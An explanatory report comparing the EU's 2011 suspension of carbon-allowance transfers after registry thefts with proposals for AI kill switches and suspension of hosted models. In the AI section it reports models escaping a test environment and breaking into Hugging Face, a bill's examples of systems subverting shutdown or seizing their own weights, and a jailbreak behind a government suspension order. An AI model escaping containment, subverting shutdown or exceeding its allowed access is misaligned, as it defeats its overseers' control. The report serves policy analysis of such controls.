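# Emergency suspension of markets, and whether compute and AI model access could be suspended in the same way

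## What it means to suspend a market, and what could be suspended in AI

An emergency suspension of a market is a temporary stop to the trades or transfers in it, which the market's operator or a regulator imposes while somebody deals with a theft, a fraud or a breakdown. Securities regulators do this to single shares. The European Commission did it to a whole market in January 2011, when it stopped transfers of emission allowances throughout the European Union after reports of thefts worth millions of euros, as Stabroek News' *EU halts carbon market as permits feared stolen* (2011) recounts. (An emission allowance is a tradable permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide.)

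Some politicians now want a comparable power over artificial intelligence. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to suspend or shut down a powerful AI system. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That month, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give state officials their own shutdown power, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports.

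If a regulator can suspend a carbon market because of a theft, could one also suspend access to a powerful AI model, or to the chips that run it? In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that nobody has made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, or when. Much of the confusion is about what would be shut off, and some of it comes from using one word for several kinds of stop.

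### Suspension and the measures that resemble it

A market-wide suspension stops everyone from trading or transferring, including participants who aren't suspected of anything. An account freeze stops only named accounts or assets, and the rest of the market continues trading. A freeze is fairer when the authorities know which accounts to target. It fails when they don't, or when stolen goods move between accounts faster than the authorities can add accounts to the freeze.

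Most of the trading halts that investors encounter are unrelated to theft. IOSCO's *Mechanisms Used by Trading Venues to Manage Extreme Volatility* (2018), a report by the international body of securities regulators, describes circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that pause trading when prices move too far too fast. They can pause a single share for seconds or minutes, or all or part of a market for a fixed time. Some exchanges instead keep trading open and reject any order outside a set price band. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a rule of that kind for American shares, called "Limit Up-Limit Down", in May 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. A circuit breaker gives traders time to reconsider their orders and ends after a set time, without anyone having to find a culprit or fix a security flaw.

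Cancelling completed trades differs from suspending a market because it reverses transfers that have already happened, so people who bought in good faith lose what they bought. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden plunge and recovery in US share prices, trading platforms cancelled some of the day's trades. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, later cited the SEC's findings that the platforms had done this opaquely.

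A permanent ban differs from all of these because nobody expects trading to resume. The SEC can follow a suspension with proceedings to revoke a company's registration, and revocation ends its status as a public company, according to the law-firm site Securities Lawyer 101.

Trading can resume after a suspension either automatically or once someone has shown that a reopening condition is met. The SEC may suspend a stock for up to ten business days. If the stock trades on a national exchange, trading then resumes automatically, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on what happens when suspensions end. If it trades over the counter (through dealers, off the exchanges), public quotation resumes only after a broker has satisfied certain rules. The difference matters in practice because the end of a suspension does not mean the SEC's concerns have gone away, according to *Trading Halts,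 Delays and Suspensions*, a guide for investors from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The European Commission took the stricter route in 2011, when it let Spain's part of the carbon market resume only after a report had given "reasonable assurances" about security (European Commission 2011).

A market-wide suspension applies to every participant, but it need not stop everything they do. In a note that Mondo Visione's *Emissions Trading* (2011) reproduces, the Commission denied having shut down the carbon market. It had blocked transfers between accounts, but companies could still receive allowances from governments and hand them in against their emissions. Futures trading also continued. In a spot trade the seller delivers at once or within days, while the parties to a future settle at a later date, so a block on delivery stops spot trading immediately but affects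 a future only if it lasts until the delivery date. Spot trading had made up less than a fifth of the carbon market's activity in 2010, and the Commission expected little effect on the rest.

The Commission could do this because official databases called registries record who holds each allowance and carry out every transfer. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers On Emissions Trading* (2011) compares them to the banking system's record of money. Unlike most things in AI, an allowance exists only as an entry in a registry, so nobody can take it elsewhere or transfer it without using the registry.

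### The tasks in every suspension

Whoever suspends a market, for whatever reason, takes on roughly the same jobs:

1. Detect the problem and find out how far it reaches.
2. Decide whether to stop, usually before the facts are in. Two days after the 2011 stop the Commission still had only a "best estimate" of how many allowances were missing.
3. Stop the transfers and tell the participants.
4. Preserve the evidence, such as access logs and the balances at the moment of the stop.
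5. Repair the weakness that let the trouble in.
6. Reopen, all at once or in stages.
7. Settle the losses: who keeps the stolen goods, and who pays for the days that honest participants lost.

Plans for AI emergencies cover the early stages of a response better than the later ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists five stages: preparing, detecting, containing, remediating and learning. It suggests concrete steps for AI companies, which could isolate the servers that answer requests, revoke customers' access, or roll back to an earlier version of the model that they know is safe. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) adds a recovery phase, in which companies and agencies study what went wrong and rehearse for the next emergency.

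The draft AI Kill Switch Act is quite detailed about how to stop a model and preserve evidence. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance by audit or, if necessary, on-site inspection. But the draft contains no test for lifting an order and no rule on who bears customers' losses. A company that wants its model back in service can petition the department or go to court. The Californian recommendations are better on reopening. Officials would withdraw an order once the imminent danger had passed, and the state's emergency services office would investigate each case afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That condition is loose,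 though, and someone would still have to decide what counts as showing that the danger has passed.

### What could be stopped in AI, and who holds the switch

Training and running a model both take compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, which a company may own or rent. Anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can run the model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights private and lets users reach the model only through the developer's servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

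A would-be suspender therefore has several possible targets:

- Access to a hosted model. The provider controls this, along with any cloud platform that offers the model to its own customers.
- Trade in compute contracts, including futures on the price of rented chips. The exchange that lists a contract controls trading in it, subject to the market's regulator.
- Rented compute. The cloud company controls it, since the customer's programs run on the cloud company's machines.
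- Data centres. The operator controls the building and its power supply, and the government on whose territory it stands can send people to the door.
- Chips. The owner controls a chip once it has left the factory, unless the manufacturer has built in some means of disabling it from afar.
- Model weights. The developer controls them while they stay secret, and after a leak or a public release every holder of a copy controls that copy.

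Of the things that could be suspended in AI, a hosted model is the most like a carbon allowance. Every request passes through the provider's servers, as every transfer of an allowance passes through a registry, and the provider can refuse all of them. The other options are less similar. A halt in compute futures trading would leave every server running. Remote control of chips is mostly a proposal so far. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) assigns its lowest readiness grade, reserved for technology without a working prototype, to hardware mechanisms that restrict what chips do. It also says that preventing the use of dangerous weights becomes very challenging once the public or malicious actors have them.

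People call all of these switches "kill switches", a term that covers any technical means that an operator keeps ready for stopping a model, a data centre or a chip on command. Anadolu Agency notes that the House bill would require companies to maintain the means of stopping their own models and to use them when ordered, but would give officials no direct access to developers' servers. For that bill at least, the term is misleading, because it suggests a switch that the government operates itself.

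Access to a hosted model can be restricted in several ways short of shutting it off. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models already in use, describes an off-switch with four steps: limiting the rate of requests, suspending a particular customer, retiring a model version on a published timetable, and terminating the whole platform in a catastrophe. It reports that four vendors offer parts of this. None of the four steps is a temporary halt for all customers, which would be the closest equivalent to suspending a market.

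| Measure in a market | How it ends | Nearest equivalent for a hosted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market-wide suspension | A set period runs out, or somebody meets a reopening condition | The provider withdraws the model from every user and means to bring it back |
| Account freeze | The authorities clear the account or seize what is in it | The provider blocks one customer |
| Price-triggered pause | The clock runs out | Nothing close; a rate limit slows use without stopping it |
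| Cancellation of completed trades | It is final | None, since a provider cannot take back an answer that a user has already read |
| Permanent ban | It is final | The provider retires the model version |

The missing step is a market-wide suspension, meaning a quick and temporary withdrawal of one model from all users. Retirement with notice is too slow and too final for an emergency, and terminating the platform takes down every other model on it. The House bill includes this step in a series of measures that escalate from throttling to disabling a single capability, then to suspension, and then to shutdown. The measures also include moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

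Texts also differ on what a shutdown covers. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined "full shutdown" to include training a model as well as operating it, and all derivatives under the developer's control. The definition would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded and modified. A stop that applies only to customers leaves out training and internal use, which can be what worries people most. *The Law of Stop* also reports that OpenAI paused some of its internal work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

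### Three reasons for acting

Barnett and colleagues list misuse and loss of control as separate risks that a halt on AI might address. The carbon market example adds a third risk, theft. People who call for a kill switch often have more than one of these risks in mind, but each requires a different kind of stop and a different repair.

The 2011 suspension was a response to theft or fraud. It kept everyone, including criminals, out of the registries until their security was improved. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks because a thief who takes model weights takes a copy, whereas a stolen allowance is a single item that leaves its owner's account. Suspending the developer's service would therefore cut off its customers but leave the thief's copy running.

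Misuse by customers is a different problem, in which somebody with ordinary access uses the model for harm, perhaps with a jailbreak, a technique for getting round its safeguards. This seems to have been the US government's worry on 12 June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no specifics and that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to comply. Blocking the offending account is usually a milder measure to consider first, provided the company can identify the account. To repair the underlying weakness, the company has to improve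 the safeguard.

An AI system may also act outside its operator's control. The House bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" centres on a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include a system that alters its own safety restrictions, subverts a shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident of roughly this kind: two of its models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, in pursuit of a narrow testing objective. Blocking a customer would not stop such a system, because no customer is involved. A suspension has to stop the program on every machine where it is running. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* therefore gives compute providers the role of suspending the hardware that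 a model would need to propagate. Repair also takes more than securing access, because someone has to work out why the system acted as it did.

The bill's sponsors drew on both misuse and loss of control. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that their press release cited both the OpenAI incident and the June order. Yet the emergency power in their draft fits neither event well. It excludes whatever happens during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. A jailbreak that harmed nobody would not obviously qualify either. On a plain reading, the draft requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct, or else interference with a shutdown order, concealment by the system, or a loss of control. The power would cover a model that obtained its own weights without permission,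 but not a person who stole them.

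## How the EU carbon market was stopped after the thefts of January 2011

In January 2011 thieves stole allowances from accounts in a few countries. The Commission stopped transfers in every country in the scheme, largely because of how the market stored allowances.

### One log and thirty registries

*Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* (Sartor, 2011) explains that each of the 30 countries in the scheme ran its own registry. The Commission ran a central record, the Community Independent Transaction Log, which linked the registries. When a Czech trader sold allowances to a German one, both countries' registries and the log recorded the transfer, and the log automatically checked it for irregularities. The check was probably little defence against a stolen password, because a transfer that a thief ordered from a real customer's account looked like any other.

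An allowance from one country was valid in every country in the market. A thief could therefore choose the registry with the worst security, send stolen allowances to an account abroad, and sell them. Good security in Germany didn't stop a German company from buying allowances stolen in Prague. Thieves could also open their own accounts, since EU law let any person hold allowances. Forest Trends' *Carbon Crooks Arrested in Romania?* (2011) quotes a broker who suspected that somebody had neglected the basic identity checks on new customers.

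The Commission and the member states already knew about the weakness. After a first theft in January 2010, they approved minimum security rules, which became binding that October. By 24 January 2011, only about half of the 27 member states had put them into effect, according to Sartor. A Commission spokeswoman told Forest Trends that the measures would have cost each country less than $10,000.

### The thefts

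In January 2010, criminals posing as registry administrators emailed thousands of firms and sent them to a fake website, where some typed in their passwords (Nield and Pereira, 2011, *Fraud on the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme*). Six German companies lost 250,000 allowances, worth over €3 million.

The thieves of the following winter also used malicious software. On 16 November 2010 somebody got into the cement company Holcim's account in the Romanian registry and took 1.6 million allowances. One million went to Italy and 600,000 to Liechtenstein, according to *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 7 April 2016*, the EU Court of Justice's ruling in a case that Holcim later brought. (Global Cement reverses the two destinations, but Nield and Pereira also say that 600,000 came back from Liechtenstein.) CemNet's *EU's CO2 permits missing from Holcim Romania registry* repeats a Commission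 spokeswoman's account of a computer virus called Nimkey. The allowances passed through further registry accounts "within hours", according to *Holcim mulls next move after EU court rejects carbon theft lawsuit*, and some ended up on exchanges in Paris and Amsterdam. Holcim valued the million allowances it couldn't trace at about €15 million.

Eight days after the Romanian theft, a company called TCEI lost 267,911 allowances from its account in the Italian registry. In the same month, the German registry closed for several days after a failed attack. On 10 January 2011, thieves took 488,141 allowances from an account belonging to the Austrian government.

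The Czech theft is the best documented. Shortly before 11 a.m. on Tuesday 18 January, somebody phoned in a bomb threat to the Prague building that housed OTE, the state-owned company that ran the Czech registry. Police speculated that the caller wanted to keep staff away from their screens during the theft. At about 11 a.m. the thieves moved some 475,000 allowances from the account of Blackstone Global Ventures, a trading firm in Brno, to an account in Estonia, and by around midday they had sold them. Blackstone's staff found the account empty at about 8 the next morning. OTE then had to search its records by hand for the stolen allowances' serial numbers, and Blackstone received them only at the end of that day.

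The Czech victims included Blackstone and the power company CEZ, which lost 700,000 allowances, according to Global Policy Forum. An OTE administrator quoted by Carbon Feed News (2011) said the registry had planned to introduce new security on 19 January, the day after the theft. The Greek cement company Halyps also lost 300,000 allowances on 18 January.

Early reports, such as Agence Europe's *CO2 market suspended following online attacks* (2011), also listed Poland and Estonia among the countries under attack. Forest Trends' sources thought the stolen allowances had only passed through some of the registries named in such reports. Nield and Pereira record no theft from either country.

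### How many allowances the thieves took

Published totals for the stolen allowances range from half a million to more than 3.5 million, mostly because they count different thefts. The lowest and earliest came from Agence Europe, which reported on 20 January that half a million allowances worth €14 each might have been stolen. That is €7 million, or roughly what Blackstone alone had lost.

The next day, the Commission estimated that roughly 2 million allowances had been stolen. It published no breakdown, but the figure seems to cover only the thefts of January 2011. *European Emissions Markets to Reopen Gradually* (Miller, 2011) reports that EU officials valued the allowances stolen in three countries at about €28 million, which is 2 million allowances at €14 each. Energy Risk's *EUA theft could severely damage carbon market, say analysts* attributes a similar sum to thefts from the Czech,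 Austrian and Greek registries.

The law firm HFW reached a total of 3.1 million stolen allowances, worth about €45 million, by adding one million from Romania. HFW's *Victim of stolen carbon credits* dates the Romanian theft to January 2011, but it happened in November 2010. The one million figure matches the part of Holcim's loss that was still missing. Nield and Pereira count all allowances stolen from November 2010 onwards, including those the owners later recovered. Their text gives a total of about 3 million, but the entries in their table add up to 3.6 million.

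| Theft | Commission (apparent coverage) | HFW | Nield and Pereira |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romania, 16 November 2010 | left out | 1,000,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Italy, 24 November 2010 | left out | left out | 267,911 |
| Austria, 10 January 2011 | included | 488,000 | 488,141 |
| Czech Republic, 18 January 2011 | included | 1,300,000 | 950,000 |
| Greece, 18 January 2011 | included | 300,000 | 300,000 |
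| Total | about 2 million | about 3.1 million | about 3.6 million |

The sources seriously disagree only about how many allowances were stolen from the Czech registry. Nield and Pereira warn that their numbers may be inexact, and 950,000 looks too low because CEZ and Blackstone alone lost 1.175 million. The Czech authorities traced nearly 1.36 million stolen allowances abroad, according to BusinessGreen's *Czechs ask EU to stop stolen carbon credits re-entering market*. If HFW's figure of 1.3 million is right, the thieves took close to 4 million allowances between November and January. Forest Trends gives a Czech figure of more than 2 million, worth €28 million, but that is probably the total for all three countries.

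Even 4 million allowances was a small share of a market that issued about 2 billion a year. Nield and Pereira put the share at 0.003%, but this is a mistake, because 3 million out of 2 billion is 0.15%. The Commission's figure of "less than 0.02%" makes sense only if it compared the thefts with about five years' worth of allowances.

### The decision of 19 January

The Commission suspended transfers from 19:00 Central European Time on Wednesday 19 January, about 31 hours after the thieves had sold Blackstone's allowances. The suspension was to last until at least 19:00 on 26 January. OPCOM's *Announcement of transitional measure* (2011), the Romanian energy exchange's copy of the notice, gives the reason as "recurring security breaches in national registries over the last two months". The member states endorsed the decision unanimously two days later. Few of them had proved by the end of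 the first week that their registries were secure, so the suspension continued, and the first registries did not reopen until 4 February.

The Commission named no article of law in its announcement, but its explanation two days later follows the wording of Article 69 of the registry rules then in force, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2216/2004* (2004). That article gave a power of suspension to the log's "Central Administrator", a post held by the head of the Commission's climate department. It originally allowed suspension only if a security breach threatened the integrity of the log, a registry or the registries system, and the back-up facilities were "similarly affected".

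The thefts easily met the condition about a breach. The Commission's explanation didn't mention the back-ups, so if the condition about them still applied in 2011, the legal basis was weaker than the Commission suggested. The European Commission (2011) rewrote the article that November. Under the new wording, a "reasonable suspicion" of a breach or of a serious security risk was enough, and the power now protected the back-ups too.

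Five weeks before the suspension, the Commission had refused Holcim's request for a very similar measure. Holcim's lawyers had asked for a halt to all transfers until the registries had the security measures that banks use. In a letter of 14 December 2010, which the CJEU quotes, a Commission official replied that this "would be disproportionate and lacks legal base".

Article 69, which had not changed since the theft from Holcim in Romania, required a threat to the system as a whole. That single theft could be seen as a problem for Holcim alone, but after the Austrian, Czech and Greek thefts a wider risk was hard to deny. In the question-and-answer note that Mondo Visione reproduces, the Commission pointed to three attacks since the start of the year and to other registries that it knew were open to the same kind of attack.

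### What stopped and what went on

The suspension covered transfers between accounts in the same registry as well as between countries. Companies' accounts also held credits issued under the Kyoto Protocol, the UN climate agreement, and the suspension covered those too. Companies could still receive allowances, surrender them against their emissions, and report their verified emissions.

The Commission said only that allocation and surrender were part of the normal yearly compliance cycle, but the scheme's rules suggest why it exempted them. Governments had to issue each year's allowances by 28 February, and companies had to surrender enough to cover the previous year's emissions by 30 April. A total suspension that lasted into spring would have made companies miss a legal deadline. The exemption also carried little risk, because a thief can't make money from either step. Allocation moves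 allowances from the state to a company, and surrender takes them out of circulation.

Sartor points out that companies could use the allowances they received in February 2011 to cover their 2010 emissions. A factory that was short of allowances and couldn't buy any could therefore still comply by borrowing from the next year's supply. Sartor adds that the same suspension at the end of 2012 would have caused real trouble, because the rules didn't allow companies to borrow from 2013.

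The exemption meant that someone who had bought stolen allowances, knowingly or not, could still surrender them, and the original owner then had little chance of recovering them. Holcim later asked the Commission to prevent this, without success.

### Spot and futures trading during the stop

Spot trading had begun to collapse before the Commission acted. The Czech, Polish and Estonian registries closed earlier on 19 January, and Carbon Feed News (2011) reports that volume on BlueNext, the Paris spot exchange, fell from 217,000 tonnes the day before to 25,000 that day. Delivery stopped entirely once the Commission's order took effect.

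Futures trading continued at broadly the same volumes as before, according to Barker (2011), *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a British minister's statement to Parliament. Barker puts futures at 90% of the market, while Sartor puts them at about 80%, which is closer to the Commission's figure. The Commission said on 25 January that the suspension had had no effect on prices, and Sartor found no unusual volatility in the weeks after the attacks.

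Green Exchange, an American trading venue, listed a "daily" contract on EU allowances that was called a future but required almost immediate delivery through the British registry. According to its notice to members, republished by Mondo Visione (2011), the exchange stopped listing new days of this contract on 20 January. For the 19 January contract day, the New York exchange NYMEX declared force majeure on delivery, meaning that an event outside the parties' control had excused them from delivering on time. Green Exchange's other futures and options traded as usual.

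The British registry was among the first to reopen, on 4 February, but Green Exchange kept the daily contract closed. Although the Commission could allow transfers again, buyers still risked receiving stolen allowances because nobody had published a complete list of the stolen serial numbers.

### Would a narrower stop have worked?

The Commission had no power to freeze particular accounts or allowances, as it had told Holcim in December 2010. Holcim argued in court that the Commission couldn't be limited to a choice between blocking the whole system and doing nothing. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2016. It held that Article 69 allowed the Commission only to suspend all access to a registry, and only if there was a systemic risk, and that no other rule Holcim cited allowed it to block stolen allowances.

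National authorities could sometimes do what the Commission couldn't. Nield and Pereira report that in the Austrian case, investigators quickly traced all 488,141 stolen allowances to accounts in Liechtenstein and Sweden, where the authorities froze and then returned them. The freeze worked because the allowances were still in accounts that investigators could identify.

The Czech thieves had sold Blackstone's allowances some 20 hours before the firm noticed that anything was missing. Thieves also split stolen blocks into smaller lots and passed them through chains of transfers, which made them much harder to trace. Every allowance had a serial number, so tracing was possible in principle, but in January 2011 it was slow and the authorities were reluctant to share what they knew. Shankleman's *Austria refuses to identify stolen carbon credits* reports that the Austrian authorities refused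 to publish the serial numbers of their own stolen allowances. The Commission said that it had no authority to publish any, according to OPCOM's *Statement on the suspension of the EU ETS national registries* (2011).

Closing registries one at a time had already failed to stop the thefts. Austria closed its registry after the theft of 10 January, but eight days later thieves emptied accounts in Prague and Greece. About half the registries were below standard, so thieves still had many others to try.

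A more serious alternative would have been to suspend only the registries with weak security and let the others keep trading with one another. The Commission had at least a rough idea of which were weak, since its spokeswoman said on 20 January that 14 of the 27 fell short. Germany had strong grounds for complaint, because its customers could not make transfers for 16 days. Its registry had required a second code, sent by text message, since November 2010 and was not among those attacked in January, according to the Federal Environment Agency's *German emissions trading registry safe for all* (2011).

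There were two reasons to suspend the secure registries as well. The Commission was relying on member states' own accounts of how secure they were, and it soon began asking for independent reports. The more important reason is that stolen allowances had moved out of weak registries. The Czech authorities traced 1.36 million of them to the United Kingdom, Estonia and Germany, and the British and German registries were among the best protected in the scheme. If the Commission had let trading continue in those two, the holders could have sold the allowances to more buyers who knew nothing of the theft.

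The suspension came too late to stop the Czech thieves from being paid. According to Forest Trends, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed officials in reporting that police had kept the hackers from getting away with more than $30 million, though if that is true, it was because of the police rather than the suspension. The suspension could keep thieves from selling anything more out of the weak registries while operators repaired them, and hold the stolen allowances in place while investigators looked for them. It couldn't settle what should happen to the allowances once they were found, so the Czech authorities still had to ask the Commission for help in keeping them off the market.

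The suspension also gave the Commission leverage over governments. Sartor notes that the Commission had little legal power to compel a member state that applied the rules badly, and about half of the registries had left its requests for better security unanswered for months. During the suspension, a country that delayed the security work kept its own companies out of the spot market. On 24 January, five days into the suspension, the Commission and the member states agreed on the minimum requirements for reopening.

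The suspension did fairly little harm, because most of the market traded in futures and the next surrender deadline was three months away. The International Emissions Trading Association, an industry body, still warned that "protracted closures" might endanger the market's liquidity, meaning how easily traders can find buyers and sellers. For companies whose registries were secure, the first week or two was an inconvenience, and the case for keeping those registries closed grew weaker with each day spent waiting for the others to become secure.

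## How the carbon market reopened and who kept the stolen allowances

The first carbon registries reopened on 4 February 2011 and the last on 20 April. The Commission's procedure for making the registries safe worked fairly well, but it had no comparable procedure for the stolen allowances, which were still circulating when trading resumed. The EU's courts were still dealing with them in 2016.

### From a security report to a restart date

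Before any registry could reopen, its country had to send the Commission a report on whether the registry met the minimum security requirements of 24 January. Agence Europe's *Two more national registers re-open this Thursday* (2011) calls these reports independent. Commission officials reviewed each one, and if it gave "reasonable assurances" that the requirements were in place, the Commission set a date and hour for the restart. In *Update on transitional measure* (2011), the European Commission promised at least 24 hours' notice on its website before any registry reopened.

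A country had to show only that it had met a minimum security standard, which is less than showing that nobody could break in. *The German Emissions Trading Registry*, from Germany's Federal Environment Agency, refers to a comprehensive check of each registry's IT security, but the Commission's own notices mention only a review of reports.

By 28 January the Commission had received the first reports, and it warned that some registries would need several more weeks. OPCOM's *Update on transitional measure* (2011) and similar reposts preserve many of the later announcements, and Agence Europe's *More than half of registries now re-opened* covers Belgium, Estonia and Luxembourg, which the reposts lack. Only 29 of the scheme's 30 registries reopened, because Iceland's had never started operating (OPCOM, *EU ETS Registries*, 2011).

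| Restart in 2011 | Registries | Running total | Days after 19 January | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 February | France, Germany, Netherlands, Slovakia, United Kingdom | 5 | 16 | European Commission |
| 11 February | Portugal | 6 | 23 | OPCOM |
| 16 February | Spain | 7 | 28 | European Commission |
| Between 16 February and 4 March | Belgium, Estonia, Luxembourg | 10 | 28 to 44 | Agence Europe |
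| 4 March | Bulgaria, Ireland, Norway | 13 | 44 | OPCOM |
| 7 March | Austria, Poland | 15 | 47 | OPCOM |
| 21 March | Finland, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden | 19 | 61 | OPCOM |
| 24 March | Czech Republic, Italy | 21 | 64 | Agence Europe |
| 30 March | Greece, Latvia | 23 | 70 | OPCOM |
| 4 April | Denmark | 24 | 75 | OPCOM |
| 20 April, 8 a.m. | Cyprus, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Malta | 28 | 91 | OPCOM |
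| 20 April, 3 p.m. | Lithuania | 29 | 91 | OPCOM |

Customers of the five best-prepared registries could not make transfers for 15 days and 13 hours. Lithuanian customers waited almost 91 days and could buy allowances again only ten days before the deadline for surrendering them. The median registry reopened on 7 March, after almost seven weeks.

The registries of Austria, Romania, the Czech Republic, Italy and Greece, which thieves had robbed since November, reopened between 7 and 30 March. Estonia's, which some reports also listed as a victim, had reopened by then. The last registries to reopen had no reported thefts. Two of these, Cyprus and Malta, ran on systems that the Commission hosted, so slow national governments can't fully explain the delay. It also meant the Commission was reviewing the security of systems it hosted, which made the check less independent.

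The return was orderly partly because operators knew beforehand what their reports had to show, and traders knew they would get a day's notice. A registry also couldn't certify itself. This mattered because about half the member states had failed to apply the earlier security rules on time, and each government had a reason to want its own companies trading again.

Reopening in stages spared the better-prepared countries a long wait. If the Commission had kept every country's registry closed until Lithuania was ready, German companies would have stayed out of the spot market for another 75 days. If it had reopened all the registries on 4 February, thieves could have gone back to 24 whose security it had not yet approved.

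### Why buyers stayed away

The Commission's condition dealt with the risk of another theft, but buyers were at least as worried about the allowances already stolen. Cundy and Nicholls (2011) interviewed traders the day before the first restart for *Five EU emissions registries to reopen Friday*. Louis Redshaw, head of environmental markets at Barclays Capital, told them that the bank wouldn't buy allowances from intermediaries, or take delivery from a futures exchange, "until there is complete resolution". He expected Barclays to be out of the exchange-based spot market for months.

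The original owner of stolen allowances might claim them back from a buyer who had not known they were stolen. If the buyer had already promised to deliver them to someone else by a certain date, that customer might sue for damages. The International Emissions Trading Association also warned that firms could face money-laundering charges for unknowingly passing on stolen allowances.

The exchanges were cautious too. ICIS Heren's *Carbon registries to reopen in five countries on Friday* (2011) reports that Green Exchange and IntercontinentalExchange (ICE) both extended their suspension of spot and daily futures trading, and that BlueNext planned to restart on 4 February. BlueNext's spokesman told Cundy and Nicholls that it would restart only after filtering out all the suspect allowances, and that it still needed a list of them. These statements all date from the eve of the reopening, so they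 show what firms intended rather than how much they later traded.

Government auctions were easier to resume because buyers dealing directly with the issuing government had less reason to worry about a previous owner. Germany planned to sell 300,000 allowances on 8 February, and the United Kingdom planned to sell 4.4 million two days later.

The European Federation of Energy Traders wanted the Commission to coordinate a public list of the stolen allowances' serial numbers, and warned that the spot market would otherwise "remain dead". A complete list would have let buyers reject stolen allowances, but it would also have shifted some of the loss onto people who had already bought them innocently, because their allowances would have become nearly worthless.

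Even with a list, traders would have needed to know who owned a stolen allowance after someone bought it in good faith, which seemed to depend on the country. Cundy and Nicholls report that in the United Kingdom a stolen allowance had to go back to its owner, even if the buyer knew nothing of the theft. In Germany and the Netherlands, lawyers presumed that a good-faith buyer kept it, though no court had tested this. The same Czech allowance might therefore belong to the victim if it was in a British account but to the buyer if it was in a German one.

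Barclays and other banks wanted the law to treat allowances like cash. A shopkeeper who accepts a stolen banknote in good faith can normally keep it, and the person it was stolen from bears the loss. The same rule for allowances would have let people trade without investigating every earlier sale. But it would have put the burden of preventing theft on owners, and a factory owner could do little about a badly secured national registry.

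### Armstrong v Winnington

The first English trial over stolen allowances concerned an earlier theft. On 28 January 2010 an employee of Armstrong, a maker of floor coverings in Germany, answered an email that seemed to come from the German registry and gave away his login details. Within hours the thief had emptied the account of its 22,000 allowances, according to *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012), a commentary on the case by the law firm Clifford Chance. A thousand went to Denmark and the other 21,000 to the British account of Winnington Networks, a trading company.

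At the time, a password was enough to move allowances out of a German account. The British registry also required a digital certificate on the user's own computer (*Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd*, High Court, 2012), so a thief would have needed that computer as well as the password. This precaution probably helps explain why the British registry was among the first to reopen a year later.

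The seller called itself Zen Holdings. Its contact claimed to represent a company in Dubai, according to Law Gazette's *Money had and received*. Winnington asked for the documents it normally used to check new customers, and Zen sent only some of them. Winnington went ahead because it didn't have to pay until the allowances had arrived. Once they had, it asked Zen to confirm that the account they came from was Zen's own, but Zen didn't reply.

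Winnington passed the allowances to its broker for resale, then paid Zen €267,645 anyway. It made a profit of €4,855.

The account number alone might have revealed the theft. According to the judgment, each number showed the account's country and whether the holder was a trader or an operator, meaning a company with a factory or power plant in the scheme. These allowances had come from a German manufacturer, but the supposed seller was a trading partner from Dubai.

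Armstrong sued Winnington for its loss. Both sides accepted that Winnington had taken no part in the email fraud. Clifford Chance's *Contentious Commentary* (2012) describes the usual problem in these cases as deciding which of "two fairly innocent parties" must take the loss, because the thieves have disappeared.

The judge, Stephen Morris, first held that an allowance was a form of intangible property, though he didn't settle which form. He then held that the thief had acquired a kind of legal title to the allowances by getting control of Armstrong's account. English law can separate legal title from the right to benefit from a thing, and the judge treated the thief as a trustee who held the allowances for Armstrong.

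Winnington was therefore liable if it had received trust property while knowing enough to make it unconscionable to keep it. The judge used a scale of five kinds of knowledge from an earlier case:

1. Actual knowledge.
2. Deliberately closing one's eyes to the obvious.
3. Deliberately and recklessly failing to ask what an honest and reasonable person would ask.
4. Knowing facts that would have revealed the truth to an honest and reasonable person.
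5. Knowing facts that would have led such a person to make enquiries.

Any of the first three was enough. The last two counted only if a reasonable person, knowing what the buyer knew, would have realised that something was probably wrong or made enquiries that revealed it. The judge ruled for Armstrong, finding that Winnington had either closed its eyes to the risk of theft or recklessly failed to follow up its own questions.

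Armstrong would also have won if the judge was wrong about the thief's title, because it would then have owned the allowances all along and could have claimed them as their owner. The judge accepted that a buyer who had paid in good faith, without notice of the theft, would have a defence to that claim, but Winnington failed that test for the same reasons. Armstrong lost only its claim for unjust enrichment, partly because Winnington had paid full value.

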